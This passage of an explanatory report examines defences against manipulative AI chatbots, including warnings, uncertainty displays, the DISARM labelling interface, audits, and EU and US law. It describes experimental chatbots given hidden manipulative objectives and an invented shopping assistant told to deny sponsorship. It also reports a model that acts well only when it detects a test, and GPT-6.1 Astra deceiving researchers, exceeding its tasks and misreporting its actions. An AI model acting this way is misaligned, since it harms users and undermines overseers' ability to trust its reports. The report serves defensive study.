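Only the warning that users could dismiss had a statistically significant effect. The compulsory reply had no detectable benefit, though with 30 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate one. The most convincing single result came from a choice between two hotels, where the chatbot praised the more expensive one with lower ratings. Half of the people without protection chose that hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who saw the dismissible warning.

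Accepting a suggestion was not always a mistake. When the chatbot used flattery, for example, it complimented people and then made a suggestion that may have been good. Poonsiriwong and colleagues still counted refusing it as resistance. They do not report whether the warnings also made people reject suggestions made without manipulation.

The detector often raised false alarms. In the group with the dismissible warning, it missed on average 1.27 of the ten planned manipulation attempts and falsely flagged 4.07 of the 18 other replies, so about a third of its alarms were false. That share would be much higher with a mostly honest chatbot. If one reply in 100 were manipulative and the detector had the same error rates, it would raise about 26 false alarms for every correct one.

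False alarms could make users ignore the detector or stop using a trustworthy chatbot. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that, in research on automation, false alarms are often why people neglect useful systems. A detector good enough for an experiment full of manipulation may therefore be unsuitable for everyday use.

### Stated uncertainty

A system can also show how likely its answer is to be right. This should help users decide which answers to doubt when the AI makes honest errors, but the effect depends on the format. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several formats and found that marking uncertainty in individual words or fragments made people agree with the AI more. Showing uncertainty about relations within the answer made people click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have relied on the AI's account of its own uncertainty instead of checking the answer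 for themselves.

Even an accurate confidence score may not improve decisions. Palod and colleagues cite research in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the system's accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. Suppose a system marks 100 answers as 70 per cent certain, and 70 of them are right. The user still can't tell which 30 are wrong. A user with no other source of advice will follow all 100 and be right 70 times, the same result as without the score. The score helps only if the user can turn to a better source, such as a colleague who would be right 80 times.

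*PaperTrail* cites two other experiments in which uncertainty displays did reduce over-reliance. In the first, highlighting the system's confidence helped people catch errors. In the second, marking uncertain words reduced over-reliance but often slowed users down. The second experiment did not reliably find that people relied on the AI more appropriately, so some may just have followed less of its advice, both good and bad.

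A chatbot's statements about how certain it is do little to protect users from deception. An operator can easily set how certain a chatbot sounds. A chatbot may also be quite certain, and correct, that a sponsored hotel has a swimming pool, while leaving out that the hotel next door is cheaper.

### Asking users to decide first

Some interfaces ask users to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, or to consider why its advice might be wrong. Researchers call these prompts cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt the habit of accepting advice without thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such prompts have reduced over-reliance, but users often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

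The prompts don't always work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with 373 people in which three prompts failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing people to think made them depend more on automation. The compulsory reply in the barking dog experiment doesn't settle whether such prompts work, because people wrote it after reading the chatbot's suggestion, without first making up their own minds.

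Deciding first also takes time on every question, including the many that the AI would have answered correctly. Suppose one answer in 20 is bad. If prompting users to decide first cuts the share of bad answers they follow from 60 to 45 per cent, it prevents 7.5 bad decisions per 1,000 questions. If each prompt adds a minute, users spend over two hours for each bad decision prevented. That may be reasonable for a doctor choosing a treatment, but not for someone choosing a film.

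Such a prompt probably helps most when the user knows something about the subject. A person who can't tell whether a rash is serious can only guess, and her guess gives her little reason to doubt the chatbot. Someone who has committed to a wrong answer may also cling to it when the AI is right. Palod and colleagues cite a comparison in which several interventions reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance.

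### Making answers easy to check

Features that make answers easier to check have better support than general warnings. Blanchard and colleagues found that these features, such as sources and noticeable inconsistencies, had the more reliable effects. In one experiment, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But explanations can help when they make checking easier. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

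People who can check an AI's claims may not do so. In the hotel task, participants could follow a link to each hotel's Google listing and see its rating, yet half of those without protection still chose the worse hotel. When Mengqi Liao and Sundar gave people false health advice, a button for checking it lowered trust only among those who clicked. An interface that showed both hotels' prices and ratings side by side would let users compare them without clicking.

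Software can do some of the checking. The researchers who studied broken links wrote a short program that tests whether each link works, but a working link may still lead to a page the sponsor wrote.

### Explaining the system's aims

An integrity explanation describes what an AI system is trying to do, on whose behalf and by what rules, whereas most explanations concern a particular answer. It addresses the possibility that a competent assistant is working for someone else, which a confidence score does not.

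Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a disclosure of this kind on 1,500 adults in Britain. Each person discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

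| What people saw | Average movement towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because people didn't need it. At least 98 per cent of each group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People learned something new from the instructions, which halved the chatbot's influence. The instructions worked better than the sycophancy banner, perhaps because they described what the chatbot was about to do and not just what it might do. The topics also differed, and people may find it easier to discount a political argument than to give up a flattering view of their own conduct.

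Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far opinions moved, not whether the arguments were sound, so the fall in persuasion does not necessarily mean that people made better judgments. Participants may have discounted good evidence along with bad. They also rated the chatbot as colder, judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

These reactions give operators a reason not to disclose. An honest campaign that publishes its chatbot's instructions loses half of its influence and some of its reputation, while a dishonest rival that publishes harmless fake instructions loses nothing. This reverses the signalling condition, because honest disclosure harms an operator more than fake disclosure does. The experiment avoided the problem because the researchers wrote the disclosure and made sure it was true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise that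 a real operator could mislead users, and argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### Whether to instil distrust deliberately

If particular protections are so unreliable, a simpler policy might be to make people doubt AI in general. Pinhanez (2021) proposed in *Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations* that interfaces should state how uncertain an AI's results are, avoid any explanation that would make users more confident in them, and lead users to "question, doubt, and distrust" both the results and the AI's overall abilities.

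Pinhanez asked Google for the size of the world economy and got about $85 trillion in English but $226 trillion in Portuguese, because the program had given total wealth instead of yearly output. Google presented both figures as plain answers, though it could have introduced them as answers to a related question. He argues that developers often hide such mistakes, and that people who never see a system fail will trust it too much. He therefore sees some benefit in famous blunders, such as IBM's Watson answering "Toronto" when a quiz question asked for a US city.

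The main objection is that distrust can also be misplaced. Pinhanez cites a study of "algorithm aversion" in which people who had seen a program make mistakes preferred a human even when they had evidence that the program performed better. He concludes that exposing errors is a practical way to create distrust. But the study also shows that such distrust can persist despite contrary evidence, and a patient who rejects a good diagnosis because of one silly error may come to harm.

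General distrust also weakens developers' incentive to build trustworthy assistants, because they gain nothing from it if users doubt every assistant equally. Pinhanez made his proposal before ChatGPT was released, and it does more harm as systems improve, because users reject more good answers for each bad one they avoid.

His case is stronger for a system that is often wrong, or one whose errors users can't see. Teaching people about manipulation also doesn't necessarily make them distrust everything. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which exposure to weakened forms of manipulation helped people tell reliable information from unreliable without making them generally distrustful. Those experiments mostly used posts and articles, so the result may not hold for a conversation in which good advice and manipulation alternate.

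### DISARM: labelling manipulation as it happens

A more targeted approach is to point out each attempt at manipulation and explain it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface called DISARM that does this. The 12 people who tried a prototype ignored a detailed panel beside the chat but liked short labels under the messages, so the final version shows little unless the user asks for more.

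DISARM interrupts the conversation once, after the chatbot's third reply, with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. A label under each reply that uses a manipulative tactic identifies the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the tactic's name, how it may work and what hidden aim it may serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label counts the tactics used so far.

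Smith and colleagues tested DISARM with 488 people in the United States. Participants rated how true eight statements were from 0 to 100, then chose a related topic from those where their belief and confidence were lowest. They all discussed it with a chatbot that had a harmful hidden objective, such as nudging someone towards risky financial decisions. The researchers randomly assigned 238 people to use DISARM and 250 to use an ordinary chat window. After seven to ten messages, everyone rated the statement again.

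Without DISARM, people moved an average of 15.30 points towards the belief the chatbot promoted. With DISARM, they moved 3.30 points, a reduction of 78 per cent. After allowing for the topics, the true difference between the groups is probably between about 8 and 16 points.

The percentage is less certain than the difference in points. People chose from topics on which they had given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise the second time people give them, even without persuasion. This may explain some of the movement in both groups. If it accounted for 3 points, DISARM would have removed almost all of the chatbot's influence. An experiment with a neutral chatbot could have measured this effect.

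DISARM also changed how people rated the chatbot. They gave these ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, before the researchers revealed the chatbot's objective.

| Statement or quality | Without DISARM | With DISARM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −1.51 |
| Ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −1.78 |
| Reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −1.55 |
| Capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −1.00 |
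| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 | +1.25 |
| I plan to act on at least some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −1.01 |

People's intention to rely on the advice fell by about a point, less than their ratings of the chatbot's ethics, reliability or intentions. Some may have decided that a chatbot with bad motives could still give useful advice, which is often true. Others may have recognised the manipulation but failed to resist it. The ratings can't distinguish these cases, and nobody had to act on the advice.

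The timing of a disclosure seems to matter. After the researchers revealed the hidden objective at the end, people who had used the ordinary chat window still rated their intention to follow the advice at 3.63. People who had seen DISARM's labels during the conversation rated theirs at 3.23 even before the reveal, and at 2.81 after it.

Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from people who used DISARM and found that 40.5 per cent offered no resistance. People disputed what the chatbot had said in 28.4 per cent of messages and challenged its intentions in only 4.6 per cent. Those who offered less resistance moved further towards the chatbot's belief, but they may just have been easier to persuade. Their compliance also points to a risk in the design, since an interface that labels manipulation but lets the chat continue may lead people to think it is safe to carry on.

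### What DISARM would need outside the laboratory

Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and hidden aim to use. DISARM took its labels from that plan, so it did not have to detect manipulation itself. A real manipulator would not supply such a plan. Smith and colleagues tried to replace the plan with a language model that classified the text of 100 replies. The model's agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49.

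Poonsiriwong and colleagues had much more success detecting manipulation, probably because the manipulation in their study was easier to see. They instructed their chatbot to do things like claim to remember the smell of bread, and two people who checked a sample of its replies for manipulation had an agreement score of 0.78. DISARM had to distinguish 17 tactics and five hidden aims in a chatbot designed to be subtle. Current detectors may therefore catch crude manipulation, which some users would notice anyway, but miss the subtle manipulation that users most need help with.

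Smith and colleagues also didn't test an honest chatbot, so nobody knows how much harm DISARM's false alarms would do. Suppose an honest assistant gives a patient good reasons to take a medicine, and would normally raise her belief in its benefits by 15 points. If a mistaken label reduced her trust as much as the correct labels did in the experiment, her belief might rise by only 3 points, and she might not take the medicine. People might instead notice that the label was wrong, but the experiment didn't test this.

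DISARM may have led some people to blame AI assistants in general for the behaviour of one. Participants rated AI assistants in general at the start, and again after learning about the hidden objective. General trust fell in both groups, by similar amounts on most questions. For example, the rating for honesty about intentions fell from 5.03 to 4.52 without DISARM and from 4.83 to 4.26 with it. However, belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell by 0.43 points with DISARM and only 0.06 without it. Everyone had learned the truth by the second rating, so the results do not show how DISARM alone would have affected general trust.

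A monitor must also be trustworthy, because it reads every message and could steer users by labelling a competitor's honest advice as manipulative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend auditing the monitor independently and running it on the user's own device, so that no other company receives the conversations.

### Testing a protection on good and bad systems

Liao and Sundar recommend studying each cue at different levels of trustworthiness. A protection against deceptive AI could be tested as follows.

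1. Prepare a good adviser and a bad one that look and sound alike. The bad one should have the fault that the protection targets, such as a hidden sponsor, and should imitate every cue that a real deceiver could afford to fake.
2. Randomly assign people to four groups, so that some use each adviser with the protection and some without it. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, each participant used both a good and a bad chatbot. With separate groups, people's experience of one adviser can't affect how they treat the other.
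3. Use the protection as it would work in practice, including a real detector's misses and false alarms.
4. Record how much good and bad advice people follow and how long they take. Measure trust and distrust separately, but do not treat a change in either as proof of protection.
5. Repeat the test over several weeks, because people may learn to ignore a warning or click through a prompt.
6. Weigh the harm prevented against the good advice lost, using a realistic estimate of how common bad advice is.

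Suppose a test of a warning produces these results.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice followed | 60% | 40% |
| Good advice followed | 85% | 80% |

The warning stops people from following a much larger share of bad recommendations than of good ones, but it can still do more harm than good because good recommendations are usually more common. If 100 recommendations in 1,000 are bad, it stops people from following 20 bad recommendations and 45 good ones. If following a bad recommendation does three times as much harm as missing a good one, the warning prevents 60 units of harm and causes 45, so it is worth having. If only 50 in 1,000 are bad, it prevents 30 units and causes 47.5. The warning breaks even at about 77 bad recommendations in 1,000, before counting the time users spend on it.

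The harm a warning does to people's use of a good adviser is also harder to detect than the protection it gives against a bad one, so a study large enough to show the protection could easily miss the harm. If each person makes one decision, an experiment needs about 95 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall from 60 to 40 per cent with the bad adviser, and about 900 per group for the same chance of detecting the fall from 85 to 80 per cent with the good one.

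## Duties of developers, deployers and regulators

Few shoppers will run a large study to find out whether an assistant deserves their trust, and they can't read its instructions or see who pays the company behind it. The developer, however, trains the model and can test how it behaves. The operator, which laws often call the deployer, runs the assistant, writes its instructions and signs contracts with sponsors. Regulators can demand records from both. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) states that, under the EU's main law on AI, each company should take the measures it is best placed to take, given its role and its control over the system.

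An invented case shows how the duties divide. A retailer called Larkfield runs a shopping assistant, Pip, on a language model rented from a developer. A manufacturer pays Larkfield to promote its vacuum cleaners, so Larkfield instructs Pip to praise them, say little about rival products and deny that anyone pays for its recommendations. Nina, a customer, asks Pip to recommend a vacuum cleaner for a small flat. Pip recommends the sponsor's model at €320 and mentions an equally good one at €240 in half a sentence. Nina buys the sponsor's model and is happy with it, as are 50,000 other customers, who together overpay by €4 million.

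| Party | What it can see or change | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and its behaviour in tests | Test whether the model will deceive users for an operator, and publish limits on operators' instructions |
| Operator (Larkfield) | Pip's instructions, the product list and the sponsor's contract | Keep payment out of the recommendations, and report failures |
| Regulator | Any records it can compel the companies to hand over | Look for hidden sponsorship and punish it |
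| User (Nina) | Pip's answer, and prices elsewhere | Compare prices before an expensive purchase |

### What developers can test before release

A developer can test Larkfield's instructions on its model before any retailer uses them. It could send the model the same 1,000 shopping requests twice, once with the instructions and once without. Suppose the sponsor's cleaner is the top recommendation 12 per cent of the time without them and 31 per cent with them. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 points, so the instructions clearly make the model favour the sponsor. The developer could then ask in each conversation whether anyone pays for the recommendations, and count the false denials.

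This test is cheap because it needs no human participants, but it measures only what the model writes. To learn whether people act on the model's output, a developer has to recruit participants, as Google DeepMind did when it tested Gemini 3 Pro on more than 10,000 people. The European Commission notes that the EU's AI Act exempts such research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

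A model may also behave well only because it recognises a test. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to detect when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by using requests that resemble ordinary ones, and they can check samples of real conversations after release.

Developers publish some of their test results in reports called system cards. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported deception in 2.1 per cent of the model's reasoning responses in conversations representative of real use, down from 4.8 per cent for an earlier model, o3. These figures mostly measure whether a model is honest about its own work and knowledge, such as whether it claims to have finished something it hasn't. Pip could get a perfect score and still carry out Larkfield's scheme, by describing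 every vacuum cleaner truthfully while steering Nina to the expensive one.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests of this kind can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). It cancelled the launch in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

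OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said one of the company's models fell short of its standards. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Jain named two evaluations on which the model did worse than the previous one. One tested whether it stayed within its authority, and the other tested whether it accurately reported its actions.

The second failing is especially serious for users of AI agents. Someone who asks an agent to cancel a subscription often sees only the agent's report that it has done so. If that report is false, the user has lost the main way to check. But "worse than its predecessor" could mean a rise from 1 to 2 per cent or from 10 to 30. The results also don't show how the model would have treated a sponsor's instructions, since both evaluations concern its honesty and obedience towards the people who give it tasks. A model could do well on both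 by promoting vacuum cleaners exactly as Larkfield told it to.

The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch because of deception. It is weaker evidence that users can count on this, because OpenAI set the standard and judged the results itself. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026).

### Published rules on honesty

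Some developers also publish rules for how their models should behave when an operator's interests conflict with a user's. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) lets operators change much about an assistant, but not make it manipulate users against the users' interests. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude (January 2026) lets operators restrict what Claude does for users, but not make it work against them.

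Under either set of rules, the model should refuse to help Larkfield deceive Nina about payment to overcharge her. Praising one cleaner and neglecting another is harder to classify, because shop assistants often do it and Larkfield could argue that Nina got a good cleaner. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, models from both companies promoted sponsored books when instructed to. A more useful rule would name the conduct, for example by barring an assistant from ranking products by payment unless it tells the user.

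Publishing a rule lets outsiders test the model against it, but the developer still has to enforce the rule. The European Commission expects developers to forbid banned uses in their contracts with operators and to act if they learn of misuse, but it does not want them to monitor everything their customers do. A developer that runs its model on its own servers could compromise by scanning operators' instructions for a few specific things, such as an order to deny being sponsored, without reading users' conversations.

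### What operators should do

Larkfield could earn money from advertising without deceiving anyone. One program would choose the products for Pip's answer without access to the list of sponsors, and another would place advertisements in a separate, labelled box. To check that the separation works, Larkfield could run the same requests with and without the sponsor's contract, and the answers should not differ by more than chance. Labelling Pip's existing answers "Sponsored" would be a poor substitute, since in the book experiment such labels had no clear effect on what people chose.

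Larkfield should also keep a dated copy of every version of Pip's instructions, with the name of whoever approved it. Without this record, nobody could later establish what the instructions were on the day Nina bought her cleaner. The record would also help Larkfield notice if an attacker had changed the instructions.

If Larkfield discovers that Pip has steered customers, it should tell those customers and the developer, who can then check whether other operators are doing the same. The law seldom requires this. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to high-risk systems and the most powerful models, and an ordinary shopping assistant is neither. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will give large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Larkfield is not a large AI developer,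 and steering a customer to an overpriced vacuum cleaner is very unlikely to count as a critical safety incident.

### Which laws would catch Larkfield

Several laws deal with deceptive or manipulative chatbots, but they differ in what an enforcer has to prove.

| Law | What someone must prove | Who can enforce it | Would it catch Larkfield? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | A manipulative technique, a distorted decision and significant harm | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Probably not |
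| EU duty to disclose AI | The provider did not ensure that people knew they were dealing with an AI, and it wasn't obvious | The same | No |
| EU law on unfair commercial practices | A misleading practice likely to change an average consumer's decision | National authorities, courts and consumers | Probably |
| US ban on deceptive practices | A claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the decision | The Federal Trade Commission | Probably |
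| California companion chatbot law | A breach of the law that injured the user | Injured users | No |
| New York companion chatbot law | A missing notice or suicide-prevention protocol | The state's attorney general | No |

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain forms of manipulation since 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission, the ban applies only when four conditions all hold.

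1. Someone has put an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it. Larkfield has.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Pip's denial that anyone pays for its recommendations is false information that misleads customers. The Commission also lists "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some things so that people miss others, as a possible subliminal technique.
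3. The technique is meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A regulator could test this by comparing what people buy with and without the sponsor's instructions.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The case against Larkfield would probably fail on the fourth condition because Nina lost only €80. The Commission considers how many people are affected, but says the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. A loss of €4 million spread over 50,000 people may therefore not qualify, while the loss of one pensioner's savings might. The ban would be much easier to apply if Pip had sold fraudulent investments. Because the ban leaves out tricks that cost each person little, Foo's Reuters report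 on the publication of the guidelines overstated it by saying that websites would not be allowed to use AI to trick users into spending money.

The ban is broad in one respect, because it does not require intent. It can cover a chatbot that learned during training to manipulate people, for example because people gave manipulative answers high ratings. A developer could not defend itself by showing that nobody told the model to manipulate users. However, the Commission says that a system that merely hallucinates may fall outside the ban, especially if its provider has told users about its limits and added safeguards.

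Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding, so courts may interpret the ban differently.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but no ban on hidden sponsorship. It also gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole authority over more AI systems, including those developed by the same corporate group as their underlying model. Larkfield rents its model from another company, so a national authority would normally handle its case. Nina could complain to that authority, but she would not get any money back under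 the AI Act.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Larkfield counts as a provider because it offers Pip under its own name. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Providers must also mark AI-generated text and images so that software can detect them. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with that rule.

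Larkfield can meet the first duty by calling Pip an "AI shopping assistant", but Nina will still know nothing about the sponsor. An AI label did not reduce the chatbot's influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, although the Commission says the notice will help people adjust their trust in what they read. The notice is more useful against a fraudster's chatbot that poses as a friend, but a fraudster is unlikely to display it.

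### Consumer law in the EU and the United States

Older laws on unfair trading fit Larkfield's conduct better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, passed in 2005, bans misleading practices that could lead consumers to make a purchase they would not otherwise have made. According to the European Commission, an authority only has to show that the practice was likely to influence an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. It does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. The directive does not require significant harm, so a loss of €80 is enough.

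Since 2022 the directive has also listed undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results among the practices that are always unfair. Even if Larkfield persuaded a court that this rule does not cover Pip, because Pip holds conversations and does not return search results, the general ban on misleading practices would still apply. Consumers harmed by an unfair practice can seek remedies such as a price reduction or compensation. If Pip ran inside an online marketplace, the EU's Digital Services Act would probably also require the marketplace to label the advertisement and name the advertiser.

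In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in trade. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

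In 2020 the FTC settled a case over a similar scheme that did not involve a chatbot. According to the FTC, LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, told readers that its rankings were objective while selling higher places to the companies it ranked. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. Pip's denial of payment would be at least as misleading.

The FTC has also acted against exaggerated claims of AI competence. In 2024 it announced a $193,000 settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

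The gaps in these laws are more in enforcement than in wording. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of section 5. Consumers can't sue under that section, although many states have similar laws that let them sue. Authorities on both sides of the Atlantic also rely heavily on complaints, but Nina and the other 50,000 don't know they have anything to complain about.

A regulator has to look for hidden sponsorship itself. It could pose as a customer, send a retailer's assistant several hundred requests and compare the recommendations with an independent ranking. A consistent preference for one brand would not prove payment, but it would give the regulator a reason to demand the assistant's instructions and the retailer's contracts, which would show whether the brand had paid.

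### The California and New York companion laws

Two US states have passed laws specifically about companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also maintain a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. A user injured by a breach can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and for legal fees.

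New York's law on AI companions has applied since 5 November 2025. New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business § 1702* requires operators to notify every user, adult or child, that they are not communicating with a human. The law requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Another section requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Users can't sue under the law, according to Mondaq's *New York's safeguards for AI companions are now in effect*, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

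Neither law would help Nina. California's companion law exempts bots used only for customer service, and New York's law concerns systems that simulate a relationship. The National Law Review points out that an older California law does cover customer-service bots, but it targets those that hide that they are bots, and Pip discloses that it is one. General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, it will probably remain unclear which of them California's companion law covers.

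The laws also leave a gap for the chatbots they do cover. Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion chatbot every evening, and it begins to recommend a sponsor's sleeping pills. The operator can comply with both companion laws by reminding him that the chatbot is not human and following the suicide-prevention rules. Neither law requires the operator to disclose the sponsor, although the man's warm relationship with the chatbot may be why he trusts the recommendation. Like Nina, he would have to rely on general consumer law.

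### Certification labels

An independent auditor could inspect assistants on buyers' behalf and label those that pass. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Scharowski, 2024) includes a study of such labels based on 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. Labels raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, particularly for high-stakes decisions. But the participants judged descriptions of AI systems, and the study does not show that labels help people tell good systems from bad ones.

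A favourable word alone may change how people see an AI system. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people a text with guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Those who read about "trustworthy" AI saw it as more benevolent and easier to use, although the two groups' judgments about three specific scenarios did not clearly differ. Pip lacks benevolence, but if Larkfield called it "trustworthy", the label might improve customers' view of Pip's intentions at no cost to Larkfield.

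A label is more trustworthy if companies can't award it to themselves. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, found mixed feelings about self-certification. One interviewee wanted a central authority so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Others worried that ordinary users would find the technical measurements on a label overwhelming or uninteresting. A simple badge avoids that problem but is easier to copy than a detailed label.

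Copying an audit badge can do more damage than a lenient audit. Suppose 900 of 1,000 shopping assistants are honest and 100 secretly favour sponsors. An auditor passes all the honest ones and mistakenly passes five of the others, so 0.6 per cent of the assistants with badges are dishonest. If 40 of the assistants that failed display the badge anyway, the share rises to 4.8 per cent. A perfect audit would reduce it only to 4.3 per cent, because the copied badges would remain. Removing the copies without improving the audit would bring it back to 0.6 per cent. EU consumer law already bans companies from displaying a quality mark without authorisation, but enforcing the ban requires finding the companies that break it.

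A genuine label can also go out of date. Larkfield could pass an audit in March, sign its sponsor in April and then change Pip's instructions in a few minutes. If just 2 per cent of the 900 honest assistants did this, the share of dishonest assistants among those that passed would rise from 0.6 to 2.5 per cent. Honest companies would suffer too once customers found out. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found that people's trust in labels was fragile when some labels were wrong.

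An informative label for Pip would have to certify both accuracy and the absence of undisclosed sponsorship. The auditor would need access to Pip's instructions and the sponsors' contracts, and would have to keep sending unannounced test requests after awarding the label. It should also publish a register of current labels so that anyone can check whether a label is genuine. Few shoppers would consult the register, but app stores and browsers could check it for them automatically.
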